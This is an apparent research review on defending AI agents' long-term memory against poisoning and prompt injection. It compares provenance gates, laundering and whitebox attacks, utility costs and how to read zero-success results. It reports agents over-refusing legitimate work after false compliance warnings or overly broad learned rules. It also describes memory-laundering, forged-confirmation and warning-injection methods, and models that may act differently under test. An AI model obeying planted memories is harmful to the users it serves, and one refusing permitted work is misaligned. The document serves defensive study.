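| Single-session information-flow rules | assume that everything in memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Lineage | blocks the action if a surviving link leads to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
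| TMA-NM | blocks the action unless the value has a trusted origin or proper confirmation | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation, so TMA-NM did not get its zeros by blocking everything.

Laundering also succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, so content scoring and the information-flow rules made no difference to it. Without a defense, the success rates were 74% for summaries, 68% for tool echoes and 61% for manufactured corroboration. If a lineage rule stopped all the corroboration attacks and none of the others, the average success rate would be (74 + 68 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 47%, which is the rate in the table.

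These results follow almost entirely from the rules. The model determines how often the agent proposes the attacker's action, and a fixed rule then allows or blocks it. Testing more models could change the 68%, but we would learn little more about the zeros.

Another experiment gives better evidence against content scoring. A language model rated how malicious each memory looked, and Louck varied the score at which the defense blocked an action. The test used three models, 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The strictest setting stopped all the attacks but also all the legitimate actions. A slightly looser setting let through 4% of the attacks and a third of the legitimate actions. Every setting that allowed all the legitimate actions also let at least 26% of the attacks succeed.

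Louck also connected TMA-NM to Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the gate and in none with it, because the gate keeps its labels in a separate record that Mem0 can't rewrite. In 128 longer trials, where the agent looked up information over several turns before acting, the gate reduced the success rate from 62% to zero.

### Were the rival defenses fair copies?

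The benchmark's information-flow rules imitate CaMeL and Fides, another system that tracks labels while an agent plans. Louck did not run either system. The rules treat all memory as clean, so they did no better than an undefended agent, even against the direct attack. Using a single-session design with memory, without further changes, risks this failure. A deployment that treated everything from memory as untrusted would behave differently.

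Like MemLineage, the lineage imitation trusts a memory when it finds no clear link to an untrusted source. Louck compared this default-allow rule on three models with a default-deny rule, which blocks the action when the source is unclear. Default-deny reduced the success rate of summary laundering from 78% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source. Tool echoes succeeded 74% of the time under both rules because they were recorded as coming from an approved tool.

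The benchmark's 47% still does not measure MemLineage itself. In its main tests, Ouyang and Hou counted everything in the model's context as a full source. In one, the agent summarized an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. The summary kept its untrusted label, and the gate blocked the action. Louck's imitation lost the link between the summary and the document at this step.

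The imitation is closer to MemLineage's other settings, which estimate how much each source influenced a memory. Ouyang and Hou tested these settings themselves on scripted cases, with an attacker who knows the design. The default settings allowed some attacks when the software had missed an untrusted source or underestimated its influence. Stricter settings stopped those attacks, but one of these settings also blocks some legitimate actions. Each case was a single check of the mechanism, so there are no success rates to compare.

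Louck acknowledges that a lineage system could stop tool echoes if each value carried a label from its origin, but classifies such a system as a version of TMA-NM. The claim that lineage defenses fail therefore depends partly on how they are defined. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a gate is unsafe if it can lose the link to an outside source or treats a tool's output as trusted regardless of its input.

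### Were the attacks strong enough?

In a separate study of the same eight models, Louck compared blunt, disguised and "whitebox" attacks. In a whitebox attack, the attacker knows how TMA-NM works and adds forged confirmations to the outside content.

| Defense | Blunt | Disguised | Whitebox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Language model that looks for malicious memories | 6.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
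| Lineage | 24.4% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With no defense in place, the whitebox attacks succeeded only half as often as the blunt ones. On Claude Opus 4.1, the success rate fell from 43% with the blunt attacks to 10% with the whitebox attacks. Researchers identified weak attacks on image classifiers by the same warning sign, an attack that does worse with better knowledge. The forged confirmations may have made the whitebox attacks easier for the models to detect. Because 78% of the whitebox attacks failed even without a defense, they were not a demanding test of the gate.

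The whitebox attacks worked better than the blunt ones against the language model, the defense that reads the text. It cut the success rate of blunt attacks by 85% but of whitebox attacks by only 42%. Louck prepared the attacks as fixed variants and doesn't report a search that revised them in response to the gate.

Louck argues that whitebox attacks fail by construction. TMA-NM counts confirmations by their origin labels, so a bank approval forged inside an outside email is still only part of that email. This is a good answer to attacks that change only the wording or the delay. If the labels are right and the gate connects them to the right action, even a long search for better wording should fail.

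That second condition did not fully hold for the whitebox figures, because the study that produced them relied on text matching, which a disguised value can evade, so wording could still matter. The main benchmark doesn't have this problem, because each memory's label came directly from its channel. Louck's answer also doesn't cover attackers who get content mislabeled, control a trusted source or mislead the user.

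Besides testing attacks designed for the paper, Louck recreated four published ones, including Trojan Hippo. These succeeded 38% of the time with no defense and in none of 1,152 trials with TMA-NM. This is some evidence that the gate works, but the attacks' inventors did not design them to beat it. Das and colleagues searched for a new email against each defense, whereas Louck used ready-made scenarios.

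Xu and colleagues likewise report that their gate blocked all 629 attacks that they adapted from recorded AgentDojo runs. All of them succeeded without a defense, and 52% succeeded against a filter that looked for risky content. The gate also blocked all the attacks adapted from 1,824 malicious web pages. In that test, each malicious page entered memory with a correct external label and no user confirmation, so a gate that worked as designed would almost certainly have blocked the attacks.

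A further set of tests, which Xu and colleagues call adaptive, contains 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions. The attacks use indirect wording and other disguises. 93% succeeded both with no defense and with the content filter, but none got past the gate. However, the researchers fixed the cases in advance, so this is a static test as this report uses the term. They also did not run CaMeL, Progent or Fides for comparison.

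Their most relevant test covers how the gate connects an action to a memory. It includes 50 attacks in which this connection is misleading or unclear, for instance because the user has confirmed a memory about something else. The gate blocked all 50, including 30 that it blocked because it could not find a clear match. This directly tests a part of the design that wording might affect, but the cases are few and come from the gate's own developers.

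### Weak points that the designers acknowledge

The designers of these gates list conditions under which the gates fail, the most basic being a wrong label. To test this, Xu and colleagues corrupted some of their gate's records. When they marked 10% of risky actions as read-only, 11% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than when they forged confirmations at the same rate. When they relabeled 10% of outside sources as the user's own history, no attack succeeded, because risky actions also require a confirmation. The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on what the gate uses the label for.

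An action can also bypass the gate, which is why Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox. Xu and colleagues point out that a gate judging each action separately may allow several low-risk actions that together do serious harm. Their tests don't fully cover this case, memory shared by several users, or authority passed from one agent to another.

Louck considers a fully compromised trusted tool the main remaining risk. TMA-NM's two-source rule protects against a single compromised source, but an attacker may control two sources that depend on the same company. A gate that only counted sources let 67% of these attacks succeed, while TMA-NM, which requires the sources to be independent, stopped them all. Requiring three sources also stopped an attacker who controlled two independent ones.

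TMA-NM can reject related sources only if someone has recorded the relationship, and Louck warns that supposedly separate sources may share a hidden dependency. The gate requires a second source only for values from untrusted memories. If a trusted tool is compromised and nothing untrusted went into the call, the tool's false answer could go straight into a payment.

An attacker may also mislead the person who approves the action. Maloyan and Namiot worry about requests that look harmless on the approval screen. They argue that showing every detail of the action should prevent most mistakes, but that people can still misread a long list. Their guarantee also fails if an attacker takes over the approval device. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a user into giving a real confirmation and leave these to the design of the confirmation screen. In the print shop, the gate might show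 the manager the new account number and its source, and she might approve it because a change of bank seems ordinary.

Finally, false memories can do harm without any action by the agent. Louck reports that planted content still strongly influenced agents' answers under every defense, including TMA-NM, which shows where a memory came from but doesn't keep it out of an answer. If the manager asked the agent for the supplier's account number and typed it into her bank's website herself, the money would go to the attacker and the gate would never check the payment.

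## Can a memory defense stop attacks and leave the memory useful?

The attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a defense, because an assistant can resist every attack and still fail at most of its ordinary tasks. When Das and colleagues ran their email assistant on GPT-5-mini without memory, no attack succeeded, but the assistant's average success rate on ordinary tasks was only 14%. With chunk search and no defense, that average rose to 99%, but 80% of the attacks succeeded.

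The attack success rate can also understate the damage. In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi points out that planted memories can push genuine ones out of the search results even if the agent never repeats the attacker's claim. The attack then counts as a failure, although the user gets no answer. The study therefore measures how much of its normal accuracy the memory keeps under attack.

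### How much should the source count?

Karunanidhi tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, on LongMemEval, a standard collection of questions about long chat histories. Adding 360 false statements to the memory cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, and the system's content screening refused none of them. They made up only 1.2% of the memory, but a false statement ranked first in the search results for every question, and a fifth of all retrieved memories were false.

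With screening no help, any protection had to come from the way Aegis ranks memories. It adds up several terms, of which two matter here:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust

Similarity measures how close a memory is in meaning to the question, with a maximum of 1. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. A planted memory therefore ranks below a genuine one only if its lead in similarity is smaller than a certain margin:

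margin = trust weight × difference in trust ÷ similarity weight

With Aegis's default weights, the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. Accuracy was 31.7% with this ranking and 30% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Suppose the print shop's manager asks for the paper supplier's account number. Her own note has a similarity of 0.50 to the question, and the false email has 0.82. The note scores 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 and the email scores 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.492, so the email ranks first.

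Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. In the print shop, the note would now score 0.470 and the email 0.369. In the experiment, accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, a little over half its level before the attack.

However, the new weights penalize all outside content, true or false. If enough of the user's own memories have a similarity of 0.5 to the question, an outside memory would need a similarity above 1 to outrank them, which is impossible. A history of about 250 rounds of conversation with one person nearly always contains enough such memories.

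In one of two further tests, Karunanidhi labeled about a fifth of the ordinary conversation as outside content and added the same false statements. The larger trust weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. But none of the relabeled conversation contained answers, so the defense also benefited from removing irrelevant material.

The other test had no attack, and the answers came from outside. Accuracy was 85.8% without the trust ranking and 4.2% with the larger weight. With that weight, the search didn't return the memory containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. The agent nearly always said it didn't know, which is safer than inventing an answer.

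The print shop is more like this last test than the one before it, because account numbers, prices and delivery dates mostly arrive by email. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with 10% of its answers in outside content would fail about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

The penalty doesn't reliably stop an attacker either. With the larger weight, 8.8% of the memories retrieved in the original attack were still false. Text written to resemble the question could get past a penalty that removed every genuine outside answer in the other test.

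Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work, because an attacker can use wording to raise a memory's similarity score by about as much as ordinary memories' scores differ. This is plausible, but Karunanidhi tested only two settings and one embedding model. Karunanidhi also suggests limiting how many retrieved memories can come from outside, instead of lowering their scores, but doesn't test this. The attacker never revised the false statements, so a lead larger than 0.32 is probably possible.

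### One exchange for each outside fact

A provenance gate can keep outside information available and ask the user before the agent acts on it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Radhika Motwani measured the drawbacks of this approach. Six current models each played a back-office assistant in five runs of 60 simulated sessions. In each run, the user stated 20 details about invented companies, such as a payout account. Another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, along with 30 planted items. Some planted items contradicted the user, some supplied a detail the user had never given, and some told the agent to send copies of material to an outside address.

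The models ran under three conditions: no defense, provenance labels they could see but were free to ignore, and rules that software enforced. In the table, attack success is the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The last three columns come from runs with no planted items and give the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | With labels | With rules | Completed alone, no defense | With labels | With rules |
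|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Without a defense, the models differed mainly in what they saved. Llama saved every planted item, while Haiku saved only 6%. But the more cautious models also failed to save genuine information. Of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, Haiku saved three and Luna saved none.

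Labels worked well when a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory about the same detail. In all 990 cases where it used one of them, it chose the trusted one. When only untrusted memories were available and the request called for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. Motwani argues that developers should enforce the rules anyway, since they can't know in advance how a model will treat labels, and an update may change that.

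All six models ended up at 86% under the rules because of how the test was built. Each run contained 105 requests with a known right answer, and 15 of them were the first to need one of the 15 outside details. For each of these, the agent asked the user once, then stored the detail as the user's own statement and didn't have to ask again. These 15 requests are 14% of the 105, which leaves 86%.

The number of interruptions therefore depends on how many different outside facts the agent needs, not on how many requests it handles. If the print shop had 40 suppliers, the manager would confirm 40 account numbers and not be asked again until one changed. But the facts in Motwani's experiment never changed, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. The amount on an invoice is a new outside fact every month, so a gate that also checked amounts would interrupt the manager much more often.

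Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku saw the untrusted label and asked the user themselves. Llama proposed the action, and the software then asked for confirmation, about 10 times per 100 requests. Sometimes the detail was missing because the model had never saved it or because untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions.

Labels alone reduced the cautious models' usefulness more than the enforced rules did. Gemini completed 70% of requests on its own with labels and 86% with rules. In the labels condition, the memory system could merge the user's answer with an untrusted note on the same topic. The merged entry became untrusted and eventually expired, so the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already told it. The enforced rules prevented such merging, so part of their advantage comes from keeping memories separate rather than from blocking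 actions. Motwani notes that Zhan and colleagues saw a stronger form of the same problem. When they gave each merged memory the label of its least trusted source, task success fell to about 5%.

Llama's 5% attack success rate under the rules depends on how often the user mistakenly approves a planted value. The simulated user approved one in ten confirmations for a planted value, and all the successful attacks came through those approvals. With a user who never made this mistake, the rate was zero. With a user who approved half of the planted values, it was 15% for Llama and 4% for Terra. It stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which never proposed an untrusted value for an action and so never asked the user to confirm one.

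The planted texts were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defense, so the attack success rates without rules are lower bounds. The rules don't depend on wording, but a person's decision to approve something does, so an adaptive test of this design would have to include attempts to mislead that person. Motwani didn't test confirmations on real people.

### Approvals as a cost and a weak point

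Whether a gate adds work for the user depends on what it replaces. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that many products already ask for approval before every consequential action. Earlier studies compared a defended agent that could not ask for approval with an undefended agent that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. This made the defenses' drawbacks look larger than they would be in such products.

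Their alternative is to count completed tasks at each level of human involvement:

completion rate at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

The test used AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. An agent that needed human approval for every consequential action completed 24% of tasks without any approvals. With basic tracking of untrusted data, the agent needed approval only when an action broke a rule, and it completed 36% without any. Fides, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model, completed 50%. A version that was given the rules and planned around them completed 59%.

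The number of approvals also fell, from an average of 48 across all completed tasks to 32 with basic tracking and 19 with Fides. Such a gate would interrupt a print shop manager less often if she approves every payment today, but more often if she currently lets the assistant pay without asking.

An agent that needs approval for risky steps completes fewer tasks when nobody is there to give it. *Flowsh* (2026) tests a command shell for agents that controls where information can flow. The agent completed 88.2% of the knowledge tasks when it could get approval for risky steps and 58.8% when every request was denied. On a set of command-line tasks, the drop was smaller, from 67.8% to 61.8%.

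A defense can interrupt users less often by asking them to approve a piece of content instead of each action based on it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where approving the email takes one decision instead of ten. But one mistaken approval then authorizes all ten actions, so counting approvals alone would make the riskier arrangement look better.

People may also stop reading requests that arrive too often, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems also weakens the mental skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect, but the argument is relevant to any security result that assumes a careful approver. This includes the AgentDojo tests of Kolluri and colleagues, where no attack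 could succeed partly because the researchers assumed that a person would stop any bad action they were asked to approve.

### Costs that accuracy can hide

Most of an agent's traffic is harmless, so a defense can cause problems every day even if no attack ever occurs. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four simple defenses on five long conversations that contained no attacks. Each run included 255 questions, and each condition had three runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the model for both the agent and the defenses that needed one.

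No defense caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the uncertainty ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points either way, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The defenses also used few extra tokens. A filter for eight suspicious phrases and a provenance check added none, a model that screened each incoming message added 1.5%, a model that judged each retrieved memory added 3.0%, and all four together added 4.5%.

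But the defense that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik settling the unclear cases, and found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. In this test, other memories usually made up for the loss. That may not happen in the print shop if only one memory contains the supplier's account number.

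These mistakes also repeated, because the model that judged memories did so again at every retrieval. It examined short extracts without the question or the original message, and it withheld each rejected memory an average of 2.4 times. The screening model examined each message once, along with its speaker, and blocked 0.4% of messages.

The provenance check did not make the memory less useful because the conversations carried no information about outside sources, so the software treated everything as the user's own. In Karunanidhi's results, accuracy fell nearly to zero once the answers came from outside. Together, these results suggest that a provenance defense can appear to do almost no harm or to make the memory almost useless, depending on how much outside information the benchmark's tasks need.

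Measured losses can also come from the experiment. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the memory-judging defense, but that defense and the agent's answers had run on a different model from the undefended agent. Changing the model with no defense accounted for 2.9 points, and chance could explain the other 1.5. Apparent gains may not come from the defense either. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the defense that screened messages, but blocking a single message changed which memories the system extracted afterward. Accuracy on one conversation shifted by 6 and 9 points even with two defenses that never blocked anything.

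A change to how an agent maintains its memory can improve both safety and utility. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) examines agents whose memory misstates what they have permission to do, with no attacker involved. When the agents updated a structured memory step by step, they carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests and 94.5% of legitimate ones. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates changed these figures to 4.3% and 96.0%, but the model had to read up to three times as much text.

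A different fix made both security and usefulness worse in one field, cybersecurity. Cerruti and colleagues told the model to record only permissions that an authorized person had granted. Unauthorized actions rose from 10.5% to 20.4%, and legitimate ones fell from 88.4% to 78.7%.

### Provoking the defense into blocking legitimate work

In an attack on availability, the attacker tries to stop a system from doing its job. A memory defense can make this possible, because an attacker who can't make the agent misbehave may still be able to make the defense overreact.

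*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) demonstrated this on SED, a defense that learns from attacks. After each task, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a general rule against it, stores the rule and applies it to later tasks.

In the experiment, the agent read content containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. But SED often wrote an overly broad rule that treated adding people as dangerous in general. The agent completed all 50 attempts at legitimate membership and invitation tasks before this episode, and 18 afterward.

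Unrelated tasks still worked, and none of 60 new injection attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate did not reveal the damage. A general utility test with few membership tasks might have missed it too.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the 50 attempts were ten repetitions of only five tasks, and a second batch gave 52% instead of 36%. The attack also needs an agent that follows the original injection. Three newer models, including Kimi-K3, ignored it, so SED had nothing to learn from. Even without an attacker, SED could learn an overly strict rule, because its judge sometimes classed legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful.

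Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first showed SED a similar but legitimate case when it wrote the rule, which raised success on the legitimate tasks from 52% to 82%. The second tested new rules on invented legitimate requests and narrowed any that blocked them, which raised success to 88%. On another model, the first remedy did better, at 72% versus 60%. Injections still failed every time, but neither remedy fully restored the lost utility.

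An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false compliance warnings in documents and other content that agents read, while the official records showed no restriction. In the print shop, such a warning could be an email claiming that payments to the paper supplier are on hold. The table shows how often, across 51 tasks, an agent that could complete a task without the false warning failed it when the warning was present.

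| Model | Standard instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

When there was no warning, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under either set of instructions. A developer who measured utility only when there was no attack would have concluded that the cautious instructions did not reduce it. Some of GPT-5.4's failures probably had another cause, since the cautious instructions also lowered its success rate when there was no warning, from 88% to 71%.

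Xiao then labeled the sources and told the agents to check a warning against official records before stopping. On 15 document tasks, completion under attack rose from 13% with the cautious instructions to 100% with this method for Gemini, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the label on the warning made little difference, because the agents could still check the records. But in a test with genuinely confidential material, agents using this method still leaked it in one to three of seven publishing tasks, depending on the model.

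### Which figures belong beside a security figure?

Bhowmik recommends reporting accuracy, wrongly withheld memories and token use together with the attack success rate. The other studies suggest two more measures: utility during an attack and the amount of work left to the user.

| Figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Task success without an attack, with the defense on and off, for each kind of task | a kind of work that the defense breaks completely |
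| Task success during an attack | genuine memories crowded out, or legitimate work refused |
| Share of genuine memories blocked or withheld | mistakes that have not yet changed an answer |
| Questions and approvals per task, with the share of bad requests the user approves | work moved to the user, and attacks the user lets through |
| Extra tokens and waiting time | the cost of running the defense |

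Readers also need to know how many test tasks depend on outside information, since this can decide the result for a provenance defense. All the figures should come from the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could quote Aegis's protection at the larger trust weight and its utility at the smaller one.

Karunanidhi would replace the attack success rate as the main measure with the share of utility that survives an attack. That works well for a memory used mostly to answer questions, but less well for the print shop. If its assistant handled 99 payments correctly and sent the hundredth to a thief, it would have kept 99% of its utility, yet the loss could still be large. For agents that can take actions that cause large losses, evaluations still need to report the attack success rate alongside utility.

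## What does a result of zero successful attacks show, and how should the remaining risk be reported?

Several of the defenses described so far stopped every attack in at least one test. Such a result is evidence about residual risk, the risk that remains with a defense in place. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials, how much the trials differed and who chose the attacks.

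### What a zero can rule out

Suppose a company tests the print shop's filter with 20 malicious emails, and none of them leads to a false payment. If the filter let one malicious email in 20 succeed, the chance of seeing no successes would still be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The company therefore can't use this result to distinguish a perfect filter from one that fails 5% of the time.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero, includes every true rate p that satisfies

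|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where n is the number of trials. The factor 1.96 makes it a 95% interval, meaning that the method captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. When the observed rate is zero, solving for p gives

highest compatible rate = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

The last three rows of the table are results that *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports for its gate, TMA-NM.

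| Trials, all without a successful attack | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 96 (with the Mem0 memory system) | 3.8% |
| 192 (each kind of laundering) | 2.0% |
| 4,032 (all attack styles, eight models) | 0.1% |

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated trials of similar cases are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 20 emails and runs each one ten times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the email, the 200 trials provide little more information than 20 would. The highest attack success rate compatible with zero successes is then about 16%, although the formula gives 1.9% for 200 trials.

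Louck's 192 trials consist of 24 on each of eight models. For any one model, zero successes in 24 trials are compatible with an attack success rate as high as 14%. Combining results across models makes sense for TMA-NM, because the same software makes the decision whichever model is running. It would make less sense for a warning in the prompt, which one model may follow and another ignore.

A trial doesn't test the defense if the agent would have ignored the attack anyway. Without a defense, Louck's agents took the attacker's action in 31% of the runs behind the last row of the table. If they behaved the same way with the gate in place, the gate had something to block in only about 1,260 of the 4,032 runs. For the attacks designed with knowledge of the gate, that number is about 300, which raises the highest attack success rate compatible with the result to 1.3%.

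The interval also covers only attacks like those in the sample. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading models with jailbreaks. Fixed templates, such as encoded text and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, so the statistical uncertainty is tiny. But an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal succeeded, usually within one or two revisions. More trials with the templates would have narrowed the interval without revealing this weakness.

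Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defense robust. At most, testers can try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and about a 64% chance in 50. Zero successes in 192 trials is compatible with a 2% rate, so the result doesn't rule out an attacker who usually succeeds within 50 emails.

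Real attempts are not independent, though, as the success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes those rates to a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of success per attempt in half of the scenarios and never works in the other half. The average success rate is 2% for a single attempt and 44% after 50 attempts, and it can never pass 50%. If every scenario had the same 2% chance per attempt, the rate after 50 attempts would be 64%.

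The curve also changes when attackers learn from their failures and do better on later attempts, as they did in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. It can change, too, if someone notices the attacks and stops them, for instance if the print shop's manager blocks the sender after a third strange email.

A curve of success against the number of attempts includes the first two effects without assuming that attempts are independent. It also shows whether a defense stops some attacks for good or only delays them. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported such results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, so even a full curve applies only to the setting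 where it was measured.

For an agent with memory, the last point on the curve may matter most, because a single successful write can affect many later sessions.

### A test, a proof and a forecast

A company selling a memory defense could make three claims to the print shop, each needing a different kind of evidence. It could say that no attack succeeded in its tests. It could say that no outside email can trigger a payment without the manager's approval, as long as certain conditions hold. Or it could predict how many fraudulent payments the shop should expect in a year.

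A proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only for the stated outcome and only while its conditions hold. Louck uses the conditions to list ways the gate could fail. If an untrusted memory triggers a payment in a system that matches the model, the attacker must have forged an origin label, compromised two independent trusted sources or taken over the approval channel.

A defense can lose all its protection when just one of its conditions fails. When Louck disabled the binding of memories to their origins, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense.

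The software may also differ from the design in the safety proof. Louck checked the gate's code in 120 configurations and with 64 combinations of confirming sources. These checks make a mistake in the gate less likely, but they don't show that every action in a real agent passes through the gate.

Maloyan and Namiot limit their analysis of OpenClaw to its April 27, 2026 code. A later update could add a way around the gate. They also mark which claims they confirmed in the code and which need a closer look. Whether an attack works also depends on the settings. One of their four example attacks works with the settings they treat as the baseline, while the other three need the owner to allow more, such as scheduled jobs or write access to the agent's workspace.

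Even if every condition holds, the proofs described earlier don't rule out a person approving a false payment or acting on a false answer.

A forecast needs information that security tests don't provide:

expected successes = attacks that reach the agent × average chance of success

Nobody knows how many attackers will target the print shop or how skilled they will be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one of those thousand attempts would be expected to succeed. But if success depends mainly on the wording, most versions of the email will probably fail everywhere, and an occasional one will work in nearly every inbox. The average success rate would then hide the possibility of a very large loss.

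Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. Its test attackers optimize against the exact scenarios and get many attempts, while real attackers typically don't know the system's details and risk detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for a company's private set-up but weaker for a widely sold assistant, because, as Piet and colleagues argue, an attacker can build a similar agent and practice on it.

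Multiplying the failure rates of several defenses can underestimate the remaining risk. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and a second check misses 5%, the two together miss 0.25% only if their mistakes are unrelated. Nasr and colleagues kept getting past combinations of filters, which suggests that text written to fool one often fools another. Anthropic's products combine a check on incoming content with a check on outgoing actions. These two checks may have fewer mistakes in common, but testers would have to measure their combined failure rate to find out.

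Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how this changes the model's behavior. The audit did not test prompt injection, so its results are a reason for caution but can't be used to correct an attack success rate.

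### What developers and public bodies report

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has the most detailed prompt-injection results of the developer documents considered here. It gives the number of attempts, the active safeguards, and separate results for different kinds of work.

One set of results comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several developers and two public bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public contests because they worked on many models.

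| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks on the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2% of the time at 15 attempts, and the rates for most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's average combines settings with very different rates. At 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

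The single-attempt rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Its Wilson interval is 0.03% to 0.16%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many runs share a scenario.

Although the table counts attempts, these attacks are static, and all of them were written for other models. People attack the models in a contest directly, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it probably makes the rates lower than those a direct attack on Fable 5.1 would produce.

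The table also combines results from Fable 5.1 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a safety classifier detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8, which happened in about half of the coding runs. Safeguards made specifically for prompt injection were off.

The results for Opus 5 show how quickly such figures can go out of date. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers had a 2.0% success rate against the model after 15 attempts when Anthropic released it in July. The September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model. Newer attacks are a likely cause of the increase, though changes in how the model was run may explain part of it.

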